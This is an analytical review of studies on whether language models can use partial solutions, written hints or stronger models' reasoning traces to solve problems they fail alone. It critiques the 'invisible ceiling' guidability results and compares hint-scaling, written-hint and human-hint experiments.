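The paper's example is a telescope problem in which the model must find the distance, in microns, between the images of two objects. Alone, the tested model gives the wrong answer, 23.3. In the abridged trace printed in the paper, the guide's opening only restates the problem. The tested model then writes the formula itself (focal length times the angle in arc seconds, divided by 206,265) and gets the right answer, 48.5. Because the printed part of the opening contains no step of the solution, the example doesn't show whether the guide helped.

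The ten tested models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of them had learned to reason through distillation, which means training a smaller model on traces written by a larger one, its teacher. Each model was tested both on its own failures, which were problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts, and on the shared failures, which were problems that every one of the ten models had solved at most once in eight attempts.

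| Tested model | Own failures, 20% prefix | Own failures, 80% prefix | Own failures, average | Prefixes containing the answer, average | Shared failures, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 14.6% | 43.0% | 28.4% | 25.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 13.6% | 42.3% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 3.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 15.7% | 45.6% | 29.8% | 23.3% | 4.1% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 18.1% | 46.0% | 32.7% | 26.9% | 5.7% |
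| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.2% | 42.8% | 29.9% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.8% | 29.9% | 19.7% | 12.1% | 6.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 11.1% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 9.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 20.8% | 49.7% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 8.7% |
| LIMO-32B | 12.6% | 30.0% | 21.5% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 14.2% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% |

The averages range from 19.7% to 35.0% on the models' own failures and from 3.0% to 9.2% on the shared failures. The often-quoted 9.2% is an average over four prefix lengths. With 80% of the guide's trace, the same model solved 14.2% of the shared failures.

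Li and Goyal conclude that the models cannot use correct guidance to get past the limits of their own ability, which they call an invisible ceiling. In their tests, ten models from several families received up to four fifths of a stronger model's reasoning, and none averaged even a 10% success rate on the shared failures. More parameters hardly helped, since the best 32-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.7%. Using a model's own teacher as the guide made no clear difference. If anything, the scores should have been too high, because 18.6% of the prefixes used for the models' own failures already contained the correct answer. If Li and Goyal are right, models trained only to reason alone can't be expected to share a line of reasoning with another model or to take a correction from an overseer.

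### Copied answers and the missing baseline

On problems they had failed alone, the models succeeded with 26.7% of the prefixes on average, while 18.6% of the prefixes contained the answer. Even if the models copied the answer every time it appeared, they must have succeeded with at least another 8.1% of all prefixes without seeing the answer.

The true figure is probably higher, because models sometimes fail even when the prefix contains the correct answer. At the 80% mark, 46.2% of the prefixes for R1-Qwen-1.5B contained the correct answer, but the model succeeded with only 43.0% of all prefixes. Subtracting the leakage rate from the success rate therefore gives only a minimum for the rate of success without a leak.

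A model that only copied answers could produce much the same rise in success with prefix length, because longer prefixes were also more likely to contain the answer. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, success rose from 14.6% to 43.0%, while the share of prefixes containing the answer rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. In nine of the ten models, that share rose by more percentage points than success did.

The shortest prefixes are more informative because few of them contain the answer. R1-Llama-8B succeeded with 20.8% of its 20% prefixes. Only 5.4% of all the 20% prefixes contained the answer, so at least 15.4% led to a correct answer that the guide had not yet stated.

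Without a fresh unaided baseline, we can't tell how many of those successes the prefixes caused, because R1-Llama-8B might have solved some of the same problems on a new attempt without them. The shortest prefixes added about 16 points if its true unaided rate was 5%, but about 9 if it was 12%. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) calls this difference between the aided and unaided success rates the prefix gain, and measures it by having each model solve the problem both with and without the prefix.

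High scores on easy problems could not make up for the missing baseline, because a model that ignored the prefix would do just as well. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 problems it could solve. Starting from the first 10% of the model's own reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 points over starting from scratch, and starting from the first half raised it by 6.4 points. When a model already solves nearly every problem, even a good prefix can raise accuracy only slightly. Problems that the tested model solves on three to five of eight attempts would be more informative, since the solve rate could rise or fall.

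### Why the shared failures look different

Most of the pessimism comes from results on the shared failures, which can be separated from the rest using the published scores. Every score on the shared set is a multiple of 1/345, so each model apparently continued 345 prefixes at each length, once each. This also means that the 9.2% and 8.7% mentioned above differ by only 7 successes in 1,380 continuations. Li and Goyal describe the shared set as the overlap of the ten individual sets, so removing it from a model's own failures leaves the problems that this model fails but at least one of the other nine does not.

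R1-Qwen-1.5B had 914 prefixes at each length, 569 of them outside the shared set. On those 569, it succeeded 23% of the time with the shortest prefixes and 66% with the longest. R1-Qwen-32B had 133 prefixes outside the shared set and succeeded 41% of the time with the shortest and 75% with the longest. Averaged over the four lengths, the ten models scored between 44% and 57% on their failures outside the shared set, compared with 3.0% to 9.2% on those within it.

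These scores come from the same guides and procedure. If the models were generally unable to continue another model's reasoning, they should have done badly on both parts.

The higher scores need the same caution as before, because they include copied answers and have no baseline. The missing baseline could be a serious problem for R1-Qwen-32B, because if it failed a problem that a weaker model solved at least twice in eight attempts, it was quite likely unlucky. Still, it succeeded with 54 of its 133 shortest prefixes, and at most 18 of the 133 contained the answer. So at least 36 of them (27%) led to a correct answer they did not contain. An unaided solve rate of 27% seems high for problems the model had failed, though eight attempts are too few to rule it out.

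The shared failures may be too hard to finish, even with good guidance, because all ten small models may lack a skill that the solution requires. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a systematic gap between how often a strategy appears in solutions and how well it works as guidance. The guide may also reach its key idea after the point where the researchers cut the trace.

A less interesting explanation is that the guides got many of these problems wrong. Li and Goyal call the guides' reasoning correct, but neither the current paper nor its earlier versions describe a check that each trace ended in the right answer. Some selection did take place, since the number of problems differs between guides, but Li and Goyal don't explain the difference. QwQ-32B supplied one trace per problem, while the other two guides supplied more than one for some problems.

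Without such a check, many of the test problems could be ones that QwQ-32B itself got wrong. Its benchmark scores imply that about 14% of its attempts on the whole pool of 1,507 questions were wrong, which is equivalent to failing roughly 210 questions. Weaker models will usually also fail the questions that QwQ-32B fails, so those questions would be concentrated in the shared set. R1-Qwen-32B's test with QwQ-32B as the guide had only 162 problems in total.

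The leakage figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Even at the 80% mark, at most 31% of the shared prefixes contained the correct answer, compared with at least 55% of the other prefixes that R1-Qwen-1.5B received. On the shared problems, the guides either took longer to reach the answer or often never reached it.

Some official answers may also be wrong, or in a form too awkward for the grader to check. The five strongest models in the study all scored between 72% and 75% on Minerva, one of the five collections, although they solved 76% to 80% of the AIME 2024 problems. Faulty questions are one of several possible causes of such a plateau.

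Suppose, for illustration, that only a third of the shared traces led to the official answer and that a model never succeeded with the others. An overall score of 9.2% would then mean that it succeeded with about 28% of the correct traces. If the model followed an incorrect trace to a wrong answer, the test would count that as a failure to use guidance, even though the model had used it.

Zhou and colleagues show that correct and incorrect traces have different effects as hints. They gave prefixes of both kinds to a group of small models. The prefix gain tended to grow as the models saw more of a trace that ended in the right answer, but it stayed low or fell when the trace ended in a wrong one. On average, this pattern was very similar across models. The effects of individual prefixes were much less consistent, and agreement was highest between models with similar unaided solve rates. A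 prefix can give a weak model a strategy it lacks while adding almost nothing for a stronger one.

Prefixes of known correct solutions also produce very different results. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a paper on training with hints, reports that success on hard problems rises almost steadily with prefix length, from the unaided rate to nearly 100%. High success near the full length is not surprising, since little of the solution remains, but a score of 14.2% after four fifths of a supposedly correct trace looks odd by comparison.

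An easy way to find out which explanation is right would be to keep only the guide traces that end in the official answer, have a person check the answer to any problem where several guides disagree with the official one, and rescore the shared failures.

### Higher scores in coding

The first version of the paper, *Measuring Off-Trajectory Math Reasoning of LLMs*, covered only mathematics and stated the 9.2% limit without qualification. The 2026 ICLR version adds tests on 1,762 coding questions. In it, Li and Goyal apply the limit only to mathematics, because the seven models tested on code scored between 20.9% and 47.3% on the failures they shared, and between 36.2% and 56.4% on each model's own failures.

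Li and Goyal attribute most of this to prefixes that already contained the answer. Searching for a number doesn't work on code, so they used answer-forcing instead. The table shows the results for each model on the problems it had failed.

| Tested model | 20% prefix, continued reasoning | 20% prefix, forced answer | 80% prefix, continued reasoning | 80% prefix, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
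| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16.9% | 16.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 17.4% | 14.5% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 29.4% | 10.4% | 70.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9% | 16.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 27.0% | 18.9% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 27.4% | 17.5% | 80.5% | 75.1% |

For the models in the first three rows, further reasoning added almost nothing, and with long prefixes it sometimes made results worse. Two of these models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, are versions of the third, R1-Qwen-1.5B, with additional training. The other four models gained 8 to 19 points from further reasoning after a short prefix, and 7 to 14 points when averaged over all prefix lengths. So on code, at least some models could do more with a partial trace than read off its result.

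A correct forced answer is also weaker evidence in programming than in mathematics that the prefix gave away the solution. A model that writes a correct program immediately after the prefix may have turned the guide's plan into working code, which is a real use of a partial hint. It might also have been able to write the program without the prefix. The model had mostly failed these problems when reasoning at length, but models can overthink easy tasks, so a forced run with no prefix is needed to tell how many it could have solved straight away.

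### Teachers, distillation and reinforcement learning

Li and Goyal found that models did not do best with the guide whose traces they had learned from, which suggests that unfamiliar style is not the main obstacle. For example, Qwen3-1.7B, which learned partly from Qwen3-235B, scored 25.6% with that guide, 31.1% with QwQ-32B and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1.

The comparison is not quite fair, because each guide came with a different set of problems. For example, Qwen3-1.7B was tested on 130 problems with DeepSeek-R1 as the guide, 175 with Qwen3-235B and 245 with QwQ-32B. Seven of the ten models scored highest with DeepSeek-R1, but this may be because its problems were easier or its traces were clearer.

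One can partly correct for this by checking whether DeepSeek-R1's advantage over QwQ-32B was larger for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than for other models. The four models distilled directly from DeepSeek-R1 scored on average 1.0 point higher with its reasoning than with QwQ-32B's. The two models distilled from QwQ-32B scored 3.3 points higher with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than with QwQ-32B's. Familiarity should have produced the opposite pattern. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it supports the paper's interpretation.

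The choice of teacher made little difference to guidability in their controlled experiment either, although it had strongly affected recovery from distractions. Students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were about equally guidable whether they had learned from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B.

Reinforcement learning did raise guidability, by 8.3 to 8.7 points, in the two models distilled from AM-Thinking-32B. Li and Goyal trained them on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, starting from a point where further distillation had stopped helping. Neither model had trained on guide traces, so learning to solve problems alone seems to have made them better at completing another model's reasoning.

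Part of that gain may have nothing to do with hints, because the same training raised the models' ordinary benchmark scores by 5.4 to 7.6 points. If the researchers used one list of failed problems throughout, the trained models would solve more of them with any prefix, or with none. If they made a new list for each version of the model, the later list would contain harder problems, and the gain would be stronger evidence that the models had learned to use hints. A new test without hints, run both before and after training, would settle this. Even if part of the gain is unrelated to hints, a modest amount of training raised the score, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that guidance cannot raise.

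### *Reasoning Relay*

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) did include unaided baselines. In its experiment, two smaller models continued solutions begun by two stronger ones on 5,000 problems from MATH. All four models wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions and were not reasoning models of the kind described so far. The tested model received the question and the unfinished solution in its prompt.

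The researchers added up the information in the guide's tokens, measured in the bits discussed earlier, and cut where the sum reached 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, rather than cutting by length. A surprising step therefore counts for much more than a predictable phrase.

| Guide (accuracy alone) | Tested model | Alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1%) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
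| Gemma-3-4B (68.1%) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8%) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8%) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Long prefixes raised scores in every pairing, by 2 to 19 points, but short ones sometimes lowered them. When given the first quarter of either guide's solution, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4 to 6 points worse than alone, too large a drop to attribute to chance with 5,000 problems. The prefix may not have caused the drop, however, because the prompt for continuing a solution was worded differently from the prompt for solving a problem from the start. Testing an irrelevant hint in the continuation prompt would have shown whether the prefix or the wording was responsible.

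The guides were often wrong here as well. Llama-3.1-70B failed 39% of the problems on its own, and the researchers still used its unfinished solutions to those problems as hints. These averages therefore mix correct hints with misleading ones and understate how much a correct partial solution can help.

Lu and colleagues argue that solutions transfer better within a family of models than between families. Their results support this only in part, because the choice of guide mattered more than whether the guide and the tested model were related. Both tested models, including the Llama model, did better with the Gemma guide at every cut. At the 75% cut, switching from the Llama guide to the Gemma guide raised Gemma-3-1B's score by 13.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 13.7, so being in the same family gave no advantage. At the two earlier cuts, the Gemma model gained about 4 points more from the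 switch than the Llama model.

*Reasoning Relay* provides evidence that partial solutions raise average accuracy. It does not report separate results for problems that the tested models almost never solve alone, so its results can't confirm or refute the ceiling that Li and Goyal describe.

### Larger and newer models

All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The largest model in the mathematics guidability test has 32 billion parameters, and the test did not include the five strongest models in the study. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a current leading model would use a hint on a problem that is hard for it.

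The study by Cheng and colleagues is the nearest repeat and includes two of the same tested models, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Llama-8B. On AIME, its tested models almost matched their guides when given complete traces, so they can't have rejected correct answers very often. But a complete trace usually states its answer near the end, after checking it. In the first 80% of a trace, the answer may appear only as a candidate that the guide is about to check, which gives the tested model more reason to reject it.

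No one appears to have repeated the guidability test on the leading models of late 2026. *Allspark* (2026) uses a similar method, in which two models take turns writing a single trace. One of them is Nemotron-3-Ultra or Kimi-K2.6, both much larger than any model in the guidability test. At each turn, the software removes the formatting marks specific to the previous model and puts the whole text into the next model's thinking. But the guide in these pairs is the weaker model, so the experiment tests whether a strong model can benefit from a weaker one's reasoning.

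*Before They Can Solve* (2026) proposes a measure for software tasks that avoids several of the problems above. It uses only a leading model's successful attempts, so a wrong guide is not an issue. It cuts each attempt just before the decisive step, which leaves that step to the tested model. The tested models are base models not yet trained to work as agents, so their unaided success rate is typically zero even over a very large number of attempts. The measure counts a task as solved if any of K continuations succeeds, but with a baseline of practically zero, lucky retries are much less of a worry than for a model that sometimes succeeds alone.

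## Tests that put hints of varying size in the question

A hint in the question can take almost any form, from half a solution to a single line of advice, whereas a researcher who has a model continue a guide's trace can choose only where to cut the trace. The results also vary widely. Some weak models failed at least 88% of the time even when given nearly the whole solution. With a few hints from a person, GPT-4 solved 13 of 15 problems that no model or method tried before had solved.

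### Three ways to adjust the help

Van Adrichem and colleagues turned existing benchmarks into series of easier versions. The problems stay the same, and the hint level H sets how much help the tested model gets. They varied the help in three ways:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words, scattered from beginning to end.
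- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the guide, influence each token as the tested model writes.

Truncation and masking can reveal quite different information at the same level. In the base problem, the first third of the solution contains none of the key idea. A random third of the words might include "divide" and "56", which would nearly give the idea away, or only connecting words.

Logit mixing puts nothing in the question. Before a model draws a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software adds the two models' scores:

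mixed score = tested model's score + H × guide's score.

It then draws the next token from the mixed scores, and both models continue from there. H can go above 1 here. At very high levels of H, only the guide's scores matter, so every tested model has the same accuracy. The guide in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose prompt contained the full solution.

The tested models came from five families. Released models of different sizes from four of them, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3, attempted AIME problems, questions from Humanity's Last Exam or both. The fifth family, Delphi, is a series of models trained on one recipe with 12 different amounts of computation, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The Delphi models were trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, so they got an easier test of 256 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, preceded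 by five worked examples.

### A law for model size and hint level

For each family and method, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single formula to the accuracy of every model at every hint level:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the model's size, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its training computation or of its number of parameters. Raising C by 1 means a tenfold increase.
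- H is the hint level.
- σ is an S-shaped function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). It climbs from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, where it equals one half.
- β₁ and β₂ set how strongly accuracy responds to size and to help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve.
- L and A are the bottom and top of the S-curve. If A is below 1, some failures remain however much help the model gets.
- F is a floor. Accuracy stays at F until the S-curve rises above it.

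The formula has six adjustable numbers per family. It missed the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 percentage points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Fitting a separate curve to every model and every hint level takes 42 to 102 numbers and roughly halves those errors, so the single formula captures most of the pattern.

The formula adds the effects of size and help, so one can substitute for the other. Above the floor, raising H by some amount has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁ times that amount. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, an extra tenth of the solution would have the same effect as raising C by 0.3, which means about doubling the training computation. The formula treats this ratio as constant within a model family, but the measured ratio varies, most of all near the floor, where additional size hardly changes the accuracy of the smaller models. The ratio also describes only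 average accuracy, so a small model given half a solution may score the same as a larger model working alone without having the larger model's abilities.

### Forecasts and rankings

To forecast a large model's unaided accuracy, the researchers fitted the formula to the smallest models in a family at all hint levels, then set H to 0 and C to the size of the large model. For the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a curve fitted to the unaided scores of the two smallest models predicted that the largest would score nearly 100%, but it scored about 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts, based on the same two models, was off by 3.0 points.

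Across the families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The averaged forecast was more accurate than the unaided curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Logit mixing did especially well on Delphi. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, it predicted the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times more computation to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while the unaided curve was 13 points too low.

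Some of this success depends on favourable conditions. When van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated the Delphi results by more than a factor of ten, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high. Their average did well because these errors partly cancelled. Logit mixing needed several training runs at most sizes, and with one run per size its average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi is also the only one of the five families designed to measure the effect of scale.

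Extra attempts also help a model, since one may succeed by luck, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with pass@k in place of hints, counting each doubling of k as one more unit of help. These forecasts were generally better than those from the unaided curve but worse than those from partial solutions. Partial solutions therefore seem to reveal differences between weak models that extra attempts do not.

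The same differences help rank models. Seven weak models had unaided accuracies between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, too close to tell apart in a few attempts. One attempt per problem with a truncated solution ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without one. It put three or four more of the 21 pairs of models in the right order than a single unaided attempt per problem did. On Humanity's Last Exam, with a partly different group of seven models, the gain was about three pairs.

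Ranking models by their hinted scores works only if the models that do better alone also do better with hints, which isn't always true. With masking on AIME, some model families gained from the hints faster than others, and ranking models by a masked attempt worked no better than ranking them by an unaided one. Solving problems and using hints are related abilities, but a test of one does not fully measure the other.

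### Truncated solutions help late

Accuracy rose smoothly with hint size under every method. With masking it rose steadily over the whole range, but with truncation it changed little until the hint contained most of the solution.

Such a curve appears even if every step is equally hard. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each remaining step right half the time. It solves the problem alone on 0.1% of attempts. With five steps shown it succeeds on 3%, with eight on 25%, and with nine on 50%. Each extra step shown doubles the solve rate, but the early doublings are too small to see on a graph of accuracy.

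A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps on individual problems. If each problem goes from failure to success at its own point in the solution, the average at hint level H is the share of problems whose turning point lies below H. With many problems and ten different solutions to each, that share can rise smoothly.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) examined individual problems by giving a model without extended reasoning more and more episodes, or segments, of a reasoning trace. Success with one length guaranteed success with the next on only 25% to 32% of the problems. On the rest, the model sometimes failed with a longer hint after succeeding with a shorter one, which the paper attributes to a few pivotal episodes and to later ones that distract the model. Chance could produce much of this pattern. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time whatever the hint, with one attempt at each of ten lengths,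 will show at least one success followed by a failure about 95% of the time. Showing that extra text does harm therefore requires many attempts at each length.

The weakest models could hardly use a truncated solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% on GSM8K even at H = 1, compared with 0.5% to 2% alone. The solution they saw lacked its final answer line, and a mask covered the answer wherever else it appeared, so typically they only had to do the last calculation. They must have failed because they couldn't do that arithmetic, didn't connect the solution to the question, or didn't write the answer in the format the grader required, not because they lacked an idea of how to solve the problem.

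Masking seemed to help the same models more than truncation did. With half of the words visible, every Delphi model above 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored more than 7%. On GSM8K, however, the researchers hid the answer throughout the solution for truncation but removed only the final answer line for masking, so the masking scores may sometimes reflect models copying the answer from the line before it.

Logit mixing raised even the weakest models to the guide's accuracy, but at that point the guide was effectively writing the solution. At moderate and high mixing levels, accuracy improved when the researchers ignored the tested model's scores. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones at the same mixing level, because their scores favored particular tokens less strongly and the guide overrode them more often. Logit mixing can therefore produce good forecasts without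 showing that a model can build on a hint.

### Hints written for the purpose

A guide can write hints that pick out what matters in a solution, instead of cutting the solution up. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each human-written solution into three separate hints that didn't reveal the final answer. They tested the hints on MATH problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 10% of the time, and on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

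On the MATH problems, accuracy rose from almost 0% without hints to about 80% with all three. The two Gemini models scored about the same without hints. The stronger model did clearly better with one or two hints, but the gap nearly closed with three because the problems had become easy for both. Three hints may cover most of a short solution, which makes the 80% less impressive, and a few points of the rise could be regression to the mean. Neither effect explains why the stronger model did clearly better with just one hint.

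Models also differed in how much they gained. On MATH, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro without hints, but it improved so much more slowly with them that the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash ended more than 30 points ahead of it. The choice of problems may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers picked problems that the Gemini models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the comparison without hints. But a similar pattern appeared on 148 olympiad-level problems that the researchers had not selected this way, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's solutions with its own. GPT-4o's win rate fell from 40.2% without hints to 26.6% with three, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 51.4% to 48.0%. So some models use written hints poorly for their ability, just as some do with masked solutions.

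Researchers can also grade hints by content rather than number. In one test, developers ran their 8-billion-parameter model for images and text four times on each of about 8,000 training problems, with hints at five levels.

| Content of the hint | Problems with no success in four attempts | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 25.56% | 40.5% |
| The core concept, with no method | 13.44% | 63.3% |
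| A possible strategy | 12.25% | 66.5% |
| A useful theorem or formula | 10.08% | 67.5% |
| The first concrete step | 8.96% | 71.8% |
| The complete solution | 0.20% | 99.0% |

The lightest hint, which pointed to the core concept, almost halved the share of unsolved problems, while the next three levels together removed only another 4.5 percentage points. This is nearly the opposite of truncation, where the first part of the help has the least effect. Regression to the mean can't explain the improvement, because every condition used the same problems, chosen before any of these attempts. But four failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so the table doesn't show how many of the problems were truly unsolvable without a hint.

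In *HintMR*, Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave small models hints one at a time and had them write a little more of the solution after each one. GPT-5.2 wrote the hints with the solution in view, and people checked and rewrote them. On 29 problems from AIME 2024, with an average of 12 hints per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 6 correct answers to 20, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from none to 13. The Qwen-based model still solved only 6 when it wrote eight solutions without hints and gave the most common answer.

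These gains probably overstate what the hints added. A dozen hints can cover nearly every step of a solution. The unaided attempts also averaged only 929 tokens, while other studies allow such models up to 32,000. A model that normally reasons at length may have failed some problems alone because it stopped too early, and a series of hints makes it keep going.

On 15 problems from AIME 2025, hints barely helped. Two of the four main models solved one or two more problems with GPT-5.2's hints, and the other two gained nothing. The test is tiny, and this time GPT-5.2 had only the final answers, with no worked solutions, so it may have written hints that led nowhere. In eight repeated runs, a fifth model gained 28 points from hints on the 2024 problems but lost about one point on the 2025 problems.

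Bad hints can substantially lower a model's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also tested hints from a small model that had not been trained to write them. With these hints, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's correct answers fell from 32 to 20 on 75 olympiad-style problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 56 to 40 on 74 problems from MATH-500.

Small models are no better at writing hints for themselves. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong answers and the right ones, and asked them to write hints that did not reveal the answer. Each model then retried the questions it had missed. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and gains tended to be smaller when the hints were longer. Some of this rise may be luck, because the models retried only the questions they had missed and would have got some of them right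 on a second try without a hint. Similar small models gained much more from GPT-5.2's hints on AIME 2024. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a hint's content matters more than simply having a hint.

### Human hints and recent leading models

Most of these tests used small or old models. For leading models of late 2026, the best evidence is still the test by Sharma and colleagues. Removing the puzzle authors' hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 percentage points on 38 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0 points on 40.

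The loss came almost entirely from puzzles with several hints:

| Model | Hints per puzzle | Puzzles | Correct with hints | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | One | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two or more | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two or more | 19 | 9 | 4 |

The noise on the puzzles without hints suggests that two hinted puzzles flipped against the trend for each model. If so, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and ±15 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to twice the measured one. The models' agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because both attempted the same puzzles.

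The researchers also didn't select these puzzles based on whether the models failed them, so the experiment can't show whether hints let leading models solve puzzles they would almost never solve alone. Unlike a mathematical hint, a puzzle hint may also tell the solver which of several reasonable answers the riddle's author had in mind. Removing such a hint makes the question vaguer as well as harder.

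An older experiment did choose problems that models had failed. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them on the first try, and 20.2% with the researchers' best automatic method, which had the model reflect on its work and look up relevant material. The researchers then picked 15 problems that no model had solved with any method, and GPT-4 solved 13 of them after a person gave it a small number of targeted hints.

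With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Even 60% is far more than lucky retries could plausibly produce on problems that every earlier method had failed to solve. The result is strong evidence that a person can help a model solve problems it fails alone. It is weaker evidence that models can use partial solutions, because a person can fit each hint to the model's latest mistake, so the help is partly feedback.

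### When the model gets the whole algorithm

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) seems at first to show that even a large hint may not help. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. The models had to write out every move, and their accuracy collapsed at about seven or eight disks. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same point.

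One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the test measured the ability to write long lists. It asked several of the same models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In preliminary tests, they nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some instances of the original study's river-crossing puzzle had no solution. This is a serious flaw in that puzzle, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi.

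The original study's results are good evidence against the objection about length. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, long before they could have run out of space. The later *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also guarded against this problem by using at most eight disks and allowing 30,000 tokens.

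Both sides can be right about what they measured. The models could already write the algorithm, so including it in the prompt added nothing new. They struggled to carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. A model that averages one error every 40 moves will complete 255 moves without a mistake 0.16% of the time, while one that averages an error every 1,000 moves will succeed 77% of the time. A useful hint for such a model would show the position of the disks partway through, which shortens the list of remaining moves. The experiment therefore shows that a hint fails when it supplies something the model already has, but it doesn't show that models cannot use hints about ideas they lack.

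### Why the results differ

The form of a hint determines which part of the problem the model no longer has to solve. A truncated solution gives the opening steps, whether or not they were difficult. A written hint can supply the idea the model is missing, which is probably why a line about the core concept can help more than the first half of a solution. An algorithm gives the method, but the model still has to apply it. A short written hint should therefore help most when the model can't find the idea, and a partly finished calculation should help most when it can't carry the idea out.

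The amount of help is hard to compare across studies because there is no common scale for three hints on a school competition problem, 12 on an AIME problem and half the words of a solution. This may explain some of the disagreement with Li and Goyal's guidability scores. Li and Goyal showed models at most 80% of a trace, and truncated solutions in the question also do little for weak models below that point. But 80% of a raw trace, which includes restatements and checks, is not the same amount of help as 80% of a polished text.

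The same hint raises the success rates of stronger and weaker models by different amounts. Suppose a hint adds 2 to the quantity inside σ in the scaling law's S-curve, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that succeeds 1% of the time alone rises to 7%, a model at 27% rises to 73%, and one at 90% rises to 98.5%. The hint is equally large in all three cases, but the weakest model gains only 6 percentage points while the middle one gains 46. On problems that ten small models all fail, every model starts near the bottom of the curve, so the law would predict a low score even with a hint. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, many problems are near the steep part of the curve, so the average score rises quickly.

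The law describes averages and can't be used to predict whether a particular problem will follow the curve. The Delphi models show that some models fail even with almost everything in view, and GPT-4o's slow improvement shows that two models with similar unaided scores may respond differently to the same hints. The existing studies change the form and amount of the hints, the models and the problems all at once. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to give weak and strong models the same key idea in several forms, on problems that each model almost never solves alone.

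## What training with hints shows

The tests described so far do not train the model. Developers also use hints in training, so that the model can later solve problems without them. If this training works because of the hints, the model must be able to use them at least occasionally.

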